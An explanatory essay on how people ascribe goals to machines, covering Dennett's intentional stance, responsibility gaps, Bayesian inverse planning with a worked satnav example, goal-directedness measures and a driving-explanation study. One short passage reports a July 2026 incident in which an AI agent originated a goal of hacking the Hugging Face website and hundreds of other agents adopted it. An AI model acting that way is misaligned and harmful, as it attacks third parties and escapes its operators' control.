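# How ascribing wants to machines affects prediction, oversight and blame

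## What it means to say that a machine wants something

Goal ascription is saying or assuming that a system wants, tries or aims to do something. People do this in everyday conversation. A driver says the satnav wants her to turn left, someone who has stayed up too late says the video site is trying to keep him watching, and a passenger in a self-driving car says it decided to stop. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about when such sentences are useful and what they commit the speaker to. Psychologists have asked whether people who think this way predict and supervise a machine any better, and whether they shift blame for its failures away from its designers.

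Each of the three sentences can be restated as a description of what the machine does. A satnav stores a map as a network of junctions and road segments, and each segment has a number, usually the estimated time to drive it. The program searches for the path with the lowest total from the car's satellite position to the destination, then reads out the next turn. "It wants me to turn left" means that the path with the lowest total it has found goes left. If the driver carries straight on, the program searches again from the new position.

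A video recommender uses records of what a viewer and others have watched to estimate how likely he is to click on each candidate video or how long he will watch it. It sorts the candidates by a score built from such estimates and shows the top of the list. The company that runs the site chooses what goes into the score. If the company chose watching time, a viewer who says "it is trying to keep me watching" comes close to describing the ranking literally. If the score also counts purchases or survey answers, he is only partly right.

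The software in a self-driving car typically uses camera, radar or laser readings to estimate where nearby objects are and where they will go next. It then compares possible paths for the next few seconds, with penalties for likely collisions, traffic violations and harsh braking. Saying that the car "decided to stop" means that a path ending at a standstill had the lowest penalty. Some newer systems replace these steps with one neural network that turns sensor readings directly into a path. Nobody can then point to a line of code that penalises hitting a cyclist, although engineers still set the network's training target.

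In all three cases, people chose the quantity that the machine maximizes or minimizes. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, makes this point about machine learning in general. Engineers supply data and an objective function, a formula that scores the system's performance, and training searches for the procedure that scores best. Hilbert uses "goal" for what the function encodes and "intention" for the human act of choosing it. The goal that onlookers attribute to a machine may be neither. In one of Hilbert's examples, a risk-scoring program in American healthcare skewed access to extra care against Black patients because its designers had used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. A nurse who said that the program was trying to find the sickest patients would have correctly described what the hospital wanted but not what the program was doing.

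### Three ways to predict one machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of what people are doing when they ascribe goals. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagines a person playing chess against a computer and asks how that person might predict its next move.

One way to predict what a machine will do is to work from its physical state and the laws of nature, which Dennett calls the physical stance. Someone playing against a computer could in principle work out its reply by tracing the electrical inputs through every circuit, but there are too many variables for anyone to do this in practice. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen when you type because the computer isn't plugged in.

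Someone taking the design stance predicts what a system will do from what its makers built it to do and how. A player who has the program can follow its instructions to work out the reply, as long as no part fails. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the everyday example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. This stance already involves purposes, since it relies on what each part is for, but describing a thing's purpose does not amount to saying that it wants anything.

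The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player facing a computer expects it to make the most rational move, given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules) and its information (the position on the board). Formal models of goal inference use the same reasoning in reverse, to infer goals from moves. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict in any other way. The method is useful even when it doesn't single out one move, because it can narrow the many legal moves in a typical position to the perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

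The stances that are easier to use assume more about the machine. A design-stance prediction fails if something breaks, while an intentional-stance prediction also fails if the design is poor. For example, a chess program that misjudges the value of a bishop will make moves that no sensible player would make, and an opponent who reasons from its goals will not see them coming. Dennett therefore has people choose a stance to suit their job. The opponent takes the intentional stance, the person redesigning the program takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance. Someone who supervises a machine may need all three.

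The thermostat is at the other end of the scale from the chess computer. One can say that it turns off the boiler because it believes the room has reached the right temperature. Dennett calls this "a handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people without much mechanical aptitude, but an engineer understands the device perfectly well without it. The worry is that if a thermostat can have beliefs, so can anything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which one might say believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and strongly wants to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put is always correct, but everybody knew that already and chose the belief and the desire to fit. The lectern doesn't qualify as having beliefs or desires because ascribing them gives the speaker no new predictive power.

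Dennett then asks what would give us more reason to say that a thermostat has beliefs about heat. There is little reason to say so of an ordinary one, because the same control mechanism could regulate the depth of water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose that engineers give it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do and makes its internal states more plainly about the temperature of a room. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a related test. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and "it wants food" covers just those cases, while no single chemical explanation does. A plain thermostat does badly on this test because one mechanism explains everything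 that its wanting is supposed to explain.

Dennett changed his wording on whether any of these machines *really* wants something. In 1971 he set the question aside, and his definition required only that ascribing beliefs and desires help to explain and predict a system's behavior. Ten years later he held that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense, because there is nothing more to being a believer. Whether the ascription helps in practice does not depend on which version is right.

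### McCarthy's thermostat and his boiler

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, distinguishes between when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine and when it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand how the machine is put together, what it has done or will do, or how to repair it.

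A thermostat passes the first test and more or less fails the second. McCarthy describes one that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy defends describing a thermostat this way as legitimate, partly, he admits, to provoke people who regard all such talk as sloppiness. He also says the description is unnecessary, because anyone can understand a simple thermostat without it.

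Mental words are more useful for larger programs, even to an engineer who has every line of the code. She usually cannot observe the program's current state directly, and a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly. She may also find a fault faster by thinking of it as a false belief. McCarthy gives the example of a time-sharing system, a kind of computer that many users shared in the 1970s, that will not run one user's program. Perhaps the system believes that he does not want to run, that he has just run, or that he has used up his quota. A technician can often check these guesses while knowing surprisingly little about the system's inner workings. Mental words used this way are a short way to state what someone knows or suspects about a machine's state.

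The shorthand can also mislead. The upstairs of McCarthy's house once became too hot because a valve had stuck. The question arose whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was, but neither device was mistaken. McCarthy reasonably concluded that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded. The story also supports Dennett's point that breakdowns call for the physical stance. McCarthy adds that ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure and most useful for those whose structure people know very incompletely. People will therefore find it hardest to catch a wrong ascription in the machines for which they most need the shorthand.

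### Four questions about a robot's mind

By the 2010s a good many researchers were studying how people think about robots, and they did not always agree on what they were asking. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, pull apart four questions that the literature had mixed up. For a self-driving car they would run as follows:

- Does the car have a mind? (the reality question)
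- Do people think that it has one? (the belief question)
- Which mental states do people ascribe to it? (the attribution question)
- Does ascribing those states help people to predict what it will do? (the intentional stance question)

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The answer to the fourth need not depend on the answer to the second, although a paper quoted by Thellman and Ziemke claimed that people adopt the intentional stance on the basis of a decision about whether the agent is capable of having intentions. In Thellman and Ziemke's example, Donald Duck chases the chipmunks Chip and Dale because they are stealing his popcorn. Adults watching the cartoon know that a drawing has no mind, but they still explain the chase by Donald's anger and the chipmunks' appetite, and can roughly predict what will happen next. Similarly, a driver may sincerely deny that her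 satnav has a mind and still say that it wants her to turn left.

Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts that this can be quite so free of commitment. Datteri argues that anyone who attributes a belief to a robot holds some belief about the robot, and that the researcher should ask which. People may think that the robot really has the mental state, that it has it only within a story, as with Donald, or that something non-mental makes the sentence true. The third seems the best reading of the satnav case, where the result of a route search makes "it wants me to turn left" true. Datteri distinguishes a fourth attitude, in which a person adopts the mental description as a working assumption for prediction without believing it. This is a good objection to the phrase "no commitment", but the cartoon example still holds, because all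 but the first of these attitudes are compatible with answering no to the belief question. The objection does mean that two people who tick the same box on a questionnaire may have meant different things by it.

Thellman and Ziemke found little agreement on the attribution question. The answers evidently depend a good deal on how the researcher asks. In the best-known study, Gray, Gray and Wegner proposed in 2007 that people perceive minds along two dimensions, agency, which covers capacities such as memory, planning and thought, and experience, which covers fear, pain and pleasure. People tended to credit robots with agency but not experience. Sytsma and Machery found a different division in 2010. Their respondents did not attribute states that feel good or bad, such as pain and anger, to robots, but were readier to grant that a robot might see red or smell a banana. When Fiala and colleagues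 let people choose between saying that a robot "knew" where a box was and saying that it had "identified" the location, people preferred "identified", which doesn't imply a mind.

### What goal ascription is not

Three other things tend to travel with goal ascription, and experiments often vary one of them while drawing conclusions about another.

Mind perception is how far people credit a thing with agency and experience. It is broader than goal ascription, and either can occur with little of the other. McCarthy's thermostat has a goal but almost no other mental features, while someone who believes that a robot feels pain credits it with a good deal of mind without saying what it wants.

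A human-likeness cue is a name, a voice, a gender or a life story that makes a machine seem like a person. A satnav with a warm voice and a woman's name computes the same route as one that only draws an arrow. A chess program that prints only coordinates has none of these cues, yet it is Dennett's model case for the intentional stance. If people trust a car more after an experimenter gives it a name, the result is evidence about the effect of human-likeness cues. The experimenter would have to measure separately whether the car also seemed to *want* something.

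Autonomy is how far a system acts without step-by-step human direction. A thermostat can run untouched for years even though its goal is trivial, while a chess program has to wait for its opponent after every move. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann describe a second sense of the word, which they call positive, as the capacity to weigh considerations and decide based on them. They argue that only this second sense bears on whether an agent can be morally responsible. A newspaper that calls a car "autonomous" is using the first sense, but its readers may well take it to mean the second.

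### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing damages

Responsibility also has several meanings that need to be separated. Lauwaert and Oimann imagine a scientist who carries a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she instead belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she also deserves blame. Her job also gives her a duty to keep the laboratory safe, and she can fail in that duty before anyone is hurt.

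Legal liability determines who must pay or face a legal penalty, and the liable party need not be the one to blame. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. Under this kind of liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect even if nobody there was careless. So when a self-driving car hits a cyclist, its software may be among the causes, the public may blame the person in the driving seat, and a court may order the manufacturer to pay. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that the car itself is not currently a suitable target for blame, because blame makes sense only for someone it can affect. Their claim is about whom people ought to blame, and finding out whom people do blame requires empirical research.

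Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines cause some harms for which no one is responsible. He holds that people can fairly be blamed only for what they could control. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual defines normal use, for which the operator is responsible, while the manufacturer is responsible for defects. This division fails for a machine that keeps learning after delivery, because it changes its own rules in response to surroundings its makers never saw. Matthias imagines an adaptive office lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and errors are part of how such a system learns. Matthias concludes that no one had enough control to be justly blamed. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes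 the gap look wider than it would if he separated them.

The main reply is that the people who design, release or use such a machine are still responsible for that choice. Lauwaert and Oimann deny that blame requires control at the moment of harm. If a driver knows he has epilepsy, sets out anyway and injures a cyclist during a seizure, most people would hold him responsible even though he couldn't control the car, because he knowingly took the risk. They say the same of someone who uses a self-driving car, since everyone can foresee that kind of accident even if nobody can foresee the particular one. They name the user as the most obvious culprit and mention the designer and producer as other candidates. Hilbert assigns responsibility to everyone involved, including whoever chose the objective function, those who trained and deployed the system, and those who should have monitored it afterwards.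 Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he says a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls the two camps fatalists and deflationists.

Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap requires only that nobody can predict what the machine will do. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) denies that unpredictability is enough, because a patient may have an allergic reaction to a drug that no one could reasonably have anticipated, and that does not open a responsibility gap for drugs. It argues that a gap would appear only if the machine had enough agency, or something like agency, to bear part of the moral responsibility itself. Talk of wanting and deciding matters to this dispute because "The car decided to stop" can sound like a claim that the car has such agency,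 although it implies no agency if it means only that stopping was the path with the lowest penalty.

Defenders of this reply acknowledge its limits. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred. Hilbert concedes that it is hard to divide responsibility among many contributors or to prove fault inside an opaque model. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a harder case, in which an AI that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute keeps running after its owner is gone. Its builders might still be traceable, but nobody is left with the job of monitoring it.

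## When a goal helps to predict a machine, in theory

A person supervising a machine needs to know what it will do next, often in a situation that has not come up before. A driver who has followed a satnav to work for a year could write down every turn it has announced, but the list won't tell her which way it will send her if the council closes a bridge on the route. If she assumes that the satnav wants to get her to the office in the least time, she can look at a map and make a decent guess at the new route, because the closure changed the roads but not the goal.

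Goals have this advantage only over what an onlooker can know about the mechanism. Someone with the satnav's code, map and traffic data could run the program and predict every turn without mentioning a goal. The driver knows only the satnav's usual directions, such as left at the second roundabout, and she can't tell which of them will stay the same if the roads change.

Dennett illustrated this with a contest between a Martian, who predicts human affairs by calculating the physics, and an Earthling, who overhears a woman on the telephone asking her husband to pick up some wine on his way home. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside the house with a bottle of wine in it, without needing to know its route, whereas the Martian has to calculate every turn. In the part of the story that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, Dennett adds that the patterns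 people describe with beliefs and desires persist despite physical variations that might as well be random.

Even infants seem to reason this way. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reviews experiments in which babies of six to twelve months watched simple shapes move on a screen. If a shape had taken an efficient path to an object, the babies expected it to take the most efficient path to the same object after the obstacles changed. The shapes had no names, voices or other human-like features, so the babies' expectations came from the movement alone.

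### What the observer has to know

Even a correct account of a system's goal helps to predict what it will do in new circumstances only if the system re-plans when circumstances change. Suppose the driver had printed her directions a year ago. Whoever wrote them also wanted to save her time, but the directions would still lead her onto the closed bridge. The satnav avoids the bridge because it works out a new route from the current state of the roads.

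A machine can re-plan in this sense without looking ahead, as long as its output changes with the situation in the way the goal requires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its policy network turns a board position straight into a move and can play at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanistic description of this network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

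The observer also has to know the machine's options. A chess player knows every legal move her computer opponent could make. But a driver may not know whether her satnav's map includes ferries or private roads, so she may wrongly expect it to send her across the river by ferry even if she is right about its goal.

Information is harder to account for, because a false belief can produce the same behaviour as a strange desire. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, point out that nobody can infer an agent's preferences from its choices without already knowing its beliefs, or infer its beliefs without knowing something about its preferences. A satnav that sends a driver down a slow country lane may be avoiding motorways, or it may have the wrong speed limit for the lane.

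### Working backwards from an act to a goal

Baker and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation that they call inverse planning. Ordinary planning starts with a goal and finds the acts that would achieve it at the lowest cost. An observer who runs this backwards starts with the act and asks which goals would have made it a sensible thing to do. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the answer:

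P(goal | act) ∝ P(act | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the act. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of the act if the machine had that goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for each goal and then scales the products to add up to one.

The observer calculates the likelihood from the total cost of reaching the goal by way of each available act. If the machine always took the lowest-cost option, that act would have a probability of one and the rest zero. Baker and colleagues allow for some noise by making the probability of each act proportional to exp(−β × cost). Low-cost acts are then the most likely, but acts with slightly higher costs still happen occasionally. The number β sets how strongly the machine favours lower costs, and a high value makes every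 act except the lowest-cost one very unlikely.

The observer can then predict the next act by working out what each goal would lead to in the new situation and averaging those predictions, giving more weight to the goals that now look more probable. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe used an earlier version of the model this way to predict what an agent would do in new situations or under new constraints.

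The 2009 study also tested whether people's guesses about goals follow this formula. Sixteen volunteers watched short clips of a dot moving through a maze with three lettered targets, and each clip stopped before the dot arrived. The researchers told them that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a target, and asked how likely each target was. A version of the model in which goals occasionally change matched the answers best. People took into account routes the dot could have taken but didn't. In some mazes the wall had a gap that would have been a short cut to target B, and when a dot went the long way round instead, people thought it less likely to be heading for B than when the wall was solid.

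In this experiment, the researchers varied the paths, the walls and the positions of the targets, but told every volunteer that the dots had goals. The results therefore concern how people work out a goal once they have assumed there is one. They don't show whether that assumption makes people better at predicting a machine.

### A satnav that takes the slower road

An invented case illustrates the formula. A driver can reach her destination in 30 minutes by motorway or 32 by a country lane, and her satnav picks the lane. She can think of three explanations. The satnav may be minimising travel time, as most do (prior 0.7). Somebody may have switched on a setting that avoids motorways by adding 20 minutes to any motorway route (prior 0.2). Or the satnav may be minimising travel time using a map that wrongly puts the lane at 28 minutes (prior 0.1).

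Let each minute count as one unit of cost and set β to 1. If the satnav wants the least time, the chance that it picks the lane is exp(−32) divided by exp(−30) + exp(−32), which is about 0.12. The same calculation for the other explanations gives the rest of the table.

| Explanation | Prior | Motorway cost | Lane cost | Chance of picking the lane | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least time | 0.7 | 30 | 32 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
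| Avoid motorways | 0.2 | 50 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Least time, lane wrongly mapped | 0.1 | 30 | 28 | 0.88 | 0.24 |

Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.083, 0.200 and 0.088, and dividing by their total of 0.372 gives the posteriors in the last column. One odd choice raises the probability of "avoid motorways" from 20% to 54%. But the driver shouldn't be at all confident in it, because the two explanations in which the satnav wants the least time still add up to 46%. Those two differ only in what the satnav has on its map.

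The driver can learn more from a second trip. This time the motorway takes 30 minutes and the lane takes 45, and the map is right about the lane. A satnav that wants the least time will almost certainly take the motorway, whether or not its map was wrong about the first lane. A satnav that avoids motorways counts the motorway as 50 minutes, so it takes the lane with a probability of 0.99. Before setting off, the driver should put the chance that the satnav takes the lane at about 53%. If it does, she can be practically certain that it avoids motorways. If it takes the motorway, the probability that it avoids motorways drops below 1%, and an ordinary satnav and one with a bad map are about equally likely.

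More trips of the second kind will never distinguish between those two explanations. She could repeat the first trip or look up the lane on the satnav's own map, which is quicker. Looking it up means switching from the intentional stance to the design stance. It's worth doing because she would need to change a motorway setting but report a map error.

The figures depend on β, which the driver has to guess. A real satnav given the same data would pick the same route every time, so the noise in the formula stands for what she can't see, such as live traffic. If she were certain of the journey times and allowed no noise, the probability of "least time" would drop to zero after the first trip. If each minute counted for a tenth as much, "least time" would still be the most likely goal, at 58%.

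Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result that supports the second trip. Inverse reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning that infers an agent's reward function (its goal in numerical form) from its behaviour. In any single environment, infinitely many reward functions may fit what an agent does. An observer who can freely design new environments needs only a small number of them to find the reward function, apart from harmless differences such as whether it counts in dollars or cents. No experiment can rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, because such an agent could behave in any way. The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally in an environment that it and the observer both know. A satnav with a faulty map breaks that assumption, so the driver has to add the fault to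 her list of explanations herself.

### A thermostat, a recommender and a car

Looking for a new case in which the explanations disagree also shows how little a goal adds for a thermostat. The device can only switch on or off, and its only information is the temperature at its sensor. If an observer takes both limits into account, "it wants the room at 20 degrees" and "it switches on below 20 and off above" lead to the same predictions. If someone puts a lamp under the sensor, both predict that the heating will go off in a cold room. If an electrician wires the thermostat to a cooler by mistake, it will turn the cooler on when the room is cold and leave it running as the room gets colder. A person who relied on the goal alone would get this wrong. She could correct her prediction by adding that the thermostat believes it is controlling a boiler, but she would only know to add that because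 she knew the rule.

A goal can be more helpful for predicting a recommender trained on watch time, but it is also easier to choose the wrong one. Imagine a man who searches for help with a dripping tap. He wants to fix it quickly, so a clear two-minute repair video would suit him best. The company wants revenue from advertising or subscriptions, which would favour a video full of advertising. The system ranks videos by how long it estimates he will watch them, so it would put first a forty-minute renovation that people like him tend to sit through. If he says "it's trying to help me fix my tap" or "it's trying to make money out of me", he is ascribing his own objective or the company's to the system. Either guess will often predict the ranking correctly, because people do watch things that help them and the company picked watch time as a stand-in for revenue. He will find out that he was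 wrong only when the objectives favour different videos.

He also knows little about the system's options and information. If his daughter uses the same account, the recommendations will reflect her viewing, and he may mistake a change in the data for a change of goal. "It's trying to get me hooked" goes further, since it implies a plan lasting weeks. A system that scores each video only for the next viewing has no such plan, although its recommendations could still get him hooked. The description would be closer to the truth if engineers trained the system on total viewing over a month.

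Guessing a self-driving car's goal correctly matters more because a mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a car stops for a woman on a zebra crossing. The passenger might think it wants to protect people, to obey the rule about crossings, or to avoid hitting anything. All three goals predict the stop. But if someone steps out between parked cars, a car that only followed the rule about crossings would drive on. If an empty cardboard box blows into the road, a car that only protected people would drive over it, while one that avoided hitting anything would brake. Engineers can test these cases in a simulator, but a passenger usually has to judge from a few ordinary stops.

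Knowing a car's goal won't help a driver predict what it will do if she is wrong about what the car has detected. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian in the dark will drive on, however heavily its software penalises collisions. A driver who thinks only about what the car wants will expect it to stop and may take over too late.

A robot taxi's choice of route can again confuse a passenger about whose objective it serves. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes a taxi that scores routes by expected time, cost and comfort. A passenger who is late for a train may assume that the taxi also puts speed first. If it takes a slower, smoother road, she may suspect the company of running up the fare. The choice may only reflect how much weight the engineers gave to comfort, but she can't tell from one journey which explanation is right.

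An AI agent's goal may come from none of these parties. *Math for AI safety* (2026) rejects the old objection that a program's goal always belongs to its human operator. It cites a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent, rather than a human, supplied the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and hundreds of other AI agents took it up.

### Testing for an agent or a device

So far the observer has assumed that there is a goal to find. Orseau and colleagues propose a way to test that assumption. The observer starts by treating a moving object as equally likely to be a "device", which reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule, or an "agent", which acts to reach a goal. She then calculates how probable each description makes the path she saw, and uses Bayes's rule to update the odds.

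They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move from its last move and whatever was in the square ahead, while an agent headed for one of the balloons, with occasional slips. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than a hundred million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were over 900 to one in favour of an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would have been unlikely to get there.

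Whether a system is classed as an agent or a device depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. One triangle set off for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. It was classed as an agent if the calculation allowed agents to switch goals, and as a device otherwise. Another triangle followed the walls and was classed as a device. Orseau and colleagues note that "turn when there is a wall in front" explains its path simply, though one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls. That seems right, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals considered, so the triangle had little chance of being classed as an agent.

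MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a rule. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer predicts a system by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal than by assuming that it picks at random. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The observer's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the move the mouse made. An observer who assumes that the mouse picks at random gives each move a probability of one half and scores −0.69. One who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, but is only moderately good at getting it, scores −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum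 for a single choice between two options.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since its behaviour is just as far from chance. The measure is zero for anything the system can't affect, and it is lower for easier goals. In one experiment, a program moved through a small grid to a target area while avoiding a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the target, the program's score for reaching it fell, although it was still choosing the best moves. Almost any path reaches an easy target, so arriving there is weaker evidence of a goal.

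The two methods can disagree about a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues regard it as a borderline case because the rule and the goal are about equally simple. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a thermostat that always switches correctly to keep a room near its setting would get the highest possible score, because the goal predicts every switch. So even when a machine scores high, an overseer may have a rule that predicts it just as well as the goal does.

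MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to cases where nobody knows the goal, such as when someone suspects that a recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but can't say in what way. The algorithm searches a class of possible goals for the one that predicts best. In the cliff experiment, this search found a goal narrower than the real one. The program headed for the nearest part of the target, so it behaved as if it wanted to reach only those squares. An overseer who relied on that answer could be surprised by what the program did if those squares were blocked.

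The method also has practical limits. The investigator has to run the system in its environment, and the calculation may be too slow for large systems. The investigator also chooses which outcomes to examine, and can miss a goal by leaving out the relevant one. A goal that predicts well in one set of conditions may also fail in another. If a car has only met pedestrians at crossings, "stop for people" and "stop at crossings" will predict its behavior equally well.

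### Can a goal be fitted to anything?

McGregor and colleagues prove that any system can be described as pursuing some goal, given suitable beliefs. If the system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same history, there is even a goal for which its actual behaviour is the only best choice. The proof attributes to the system a belief that it will lose all hope of success if it ever behaves differently. Under this approach, the satnav that picked the lane can be described as wanting to pick it. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the companion paper containing the proofs, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether behaviour alone can distinguish agents from other things, even in principle.

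This is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that a machine has goals, but a smaller one for anyone trying to predict what it will do. Saying that the satnav "wanted to pick the lane" doesn't help the driver predict what it will do on her second trip, because she can't fill in the goal until she has seen what it does. Dennett's example of a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is has the same defect. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework can't identify which descriptions are useful, but doubt that the trick goal would ever be useful. MacDermott and colleagues rule out the trick goal by measuring goals over outcomes in the world and excluding the system's own actions.

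Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out artificial goals if the observer is also unsure how rational the agent is, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about machines that infer what humans want, but the argument also applies to humans inferring what machines want. A satnav whose goal is the shortest journey and that always picks the best route behaves exactly like one whose goal is the longest journey and that always picks the worst route for that goal. The second description is hardly more complicated than the first. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, similarly find that if an agent doesn't discount future rewards at a constant rate, its behaviour may not reveal enough to work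 out which course of action would be best for it.

The driver can ignore the perverse satnav when she predicts a route, because both descriptions predict the same one. The difference between them would matter if she had to decide whether an unwanted route was a mistake or the machine's aim, since she can't tell from its behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions from outside the behaviour. For a machine, some of these can come from its makers, who know what they told it to minimise.

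Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that a goal has no natural level of detail. A mouse heading for cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also imagine a mouse in a maze where every path leads to a black hole, so wandering at random reaches it as well as any other strategy. They argue that whether this mouse is pursuing the black hole depends on how the investigator sets up the model. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively and that the scores describe how well a formal model fits a system. They don't object to using the scores as a practical tool, provided people state the assumptions behind them.

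The level of detail in a goal matters to an overseer only where it changes a prediction. "Any cheese" and "any food" lead to the same predictions when the mouse is offered cheese, but to different ones when it is offered an olive. The overseer may not know in advance which cases will come up, and a goal she has checked on a hundred ordinary days may be too broad or too narrow for an unusual one.

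Other agents make prediction even harder. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse that watches the first, so each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out exactly. Similarly, when a driver meets a self-driving car at a narrow bridge, even if she knows that it wants to cross safely, she still has to guess what it expects her to do.

Inspecting a machine's internals may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 very simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tested whether a second program could identify the task from a network's raw weights, the internal numbers set by training. It did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. The result is weak evidence about larger systems, since the networks were tiny and the second program had only their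 weights, with no data on the networks as they ran.

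## What people say when asked to explain vehicles and robots

Thinking of a machine in terms of goals may help people predict it better, but this matters only if people do think of machines that way. Researchers have mostly tested whether they do by asking them. Participants watched a clip or looked at a picture of a car or robot, then explained in writing what it did or rated explanations that other people wrote. The researchers usually varied the wording of the question or whether a human or a machine was acting, and they did not vary the machine's goal.

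### Fourteen driving scenes

For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues made 14 short animated clips of traffic seen from above. In each clip, a blue car does something an onlooker might want explained. In one it brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road from behind a truck, and in another it joins a motorway slowly because bushes block the view. Fifty-four people in the United States watched seven clips each. Half read throughout that the blue vehicle was a "self-driving car", and the other half read only that it was a "car".

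The researchers told these writers where the blue car was heading and asked four questions about each clip. They asked for a plain description and a goal-based explanation of why the car took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal". They also asked for a mechanistic explanation of how the scene had influenced the car, and a counterfactual describing changes to the scene that would make the car act differently. The researchers have published the 1,347 usable answers, with the ratings, as the Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions dataset.

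They then recruited 382 other people to rate the answers, and excluded 26 for failing attention checks. Each rater had a short lesson on the types of explanation, watched one clip without learning the car's destination, and rated 13 answers to the last three questions. The raters scored each answer from one to five on how satisfying, complete and detailed it was. These three scores were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into a single measure of quality.

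In one clip the car turns right at a corner where a building blocks the view, then stops for pedestrians. These are some of the explanations it received, in shortened form, with their average quality scores:

| Question | A well-rated answer | A badly rated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based | It acted to obey the traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) | It just followed the directions (2.1) |
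| Mechanistic | The waiting pedestrians made it stop, and the sharp turn made it slow down (4.8) | The zebra crossing influenced it a bit (2.0) |
| Counterfactual | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up straight away (4.3) | It could have kept going and maybe hit the people (2.1) |

Across all the clips, answers to the goal question scored higher than answers to the counterfactual question. The difference was small for ratings on a five-point scale, with a coefficient of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13). Answers to the mechanistic question did just as well against the counterfactual ones, with a coefficient of 0.10, so the comparison gives no reason to think that people prefer hearing about a car's goal to hearing about what caused it to act.

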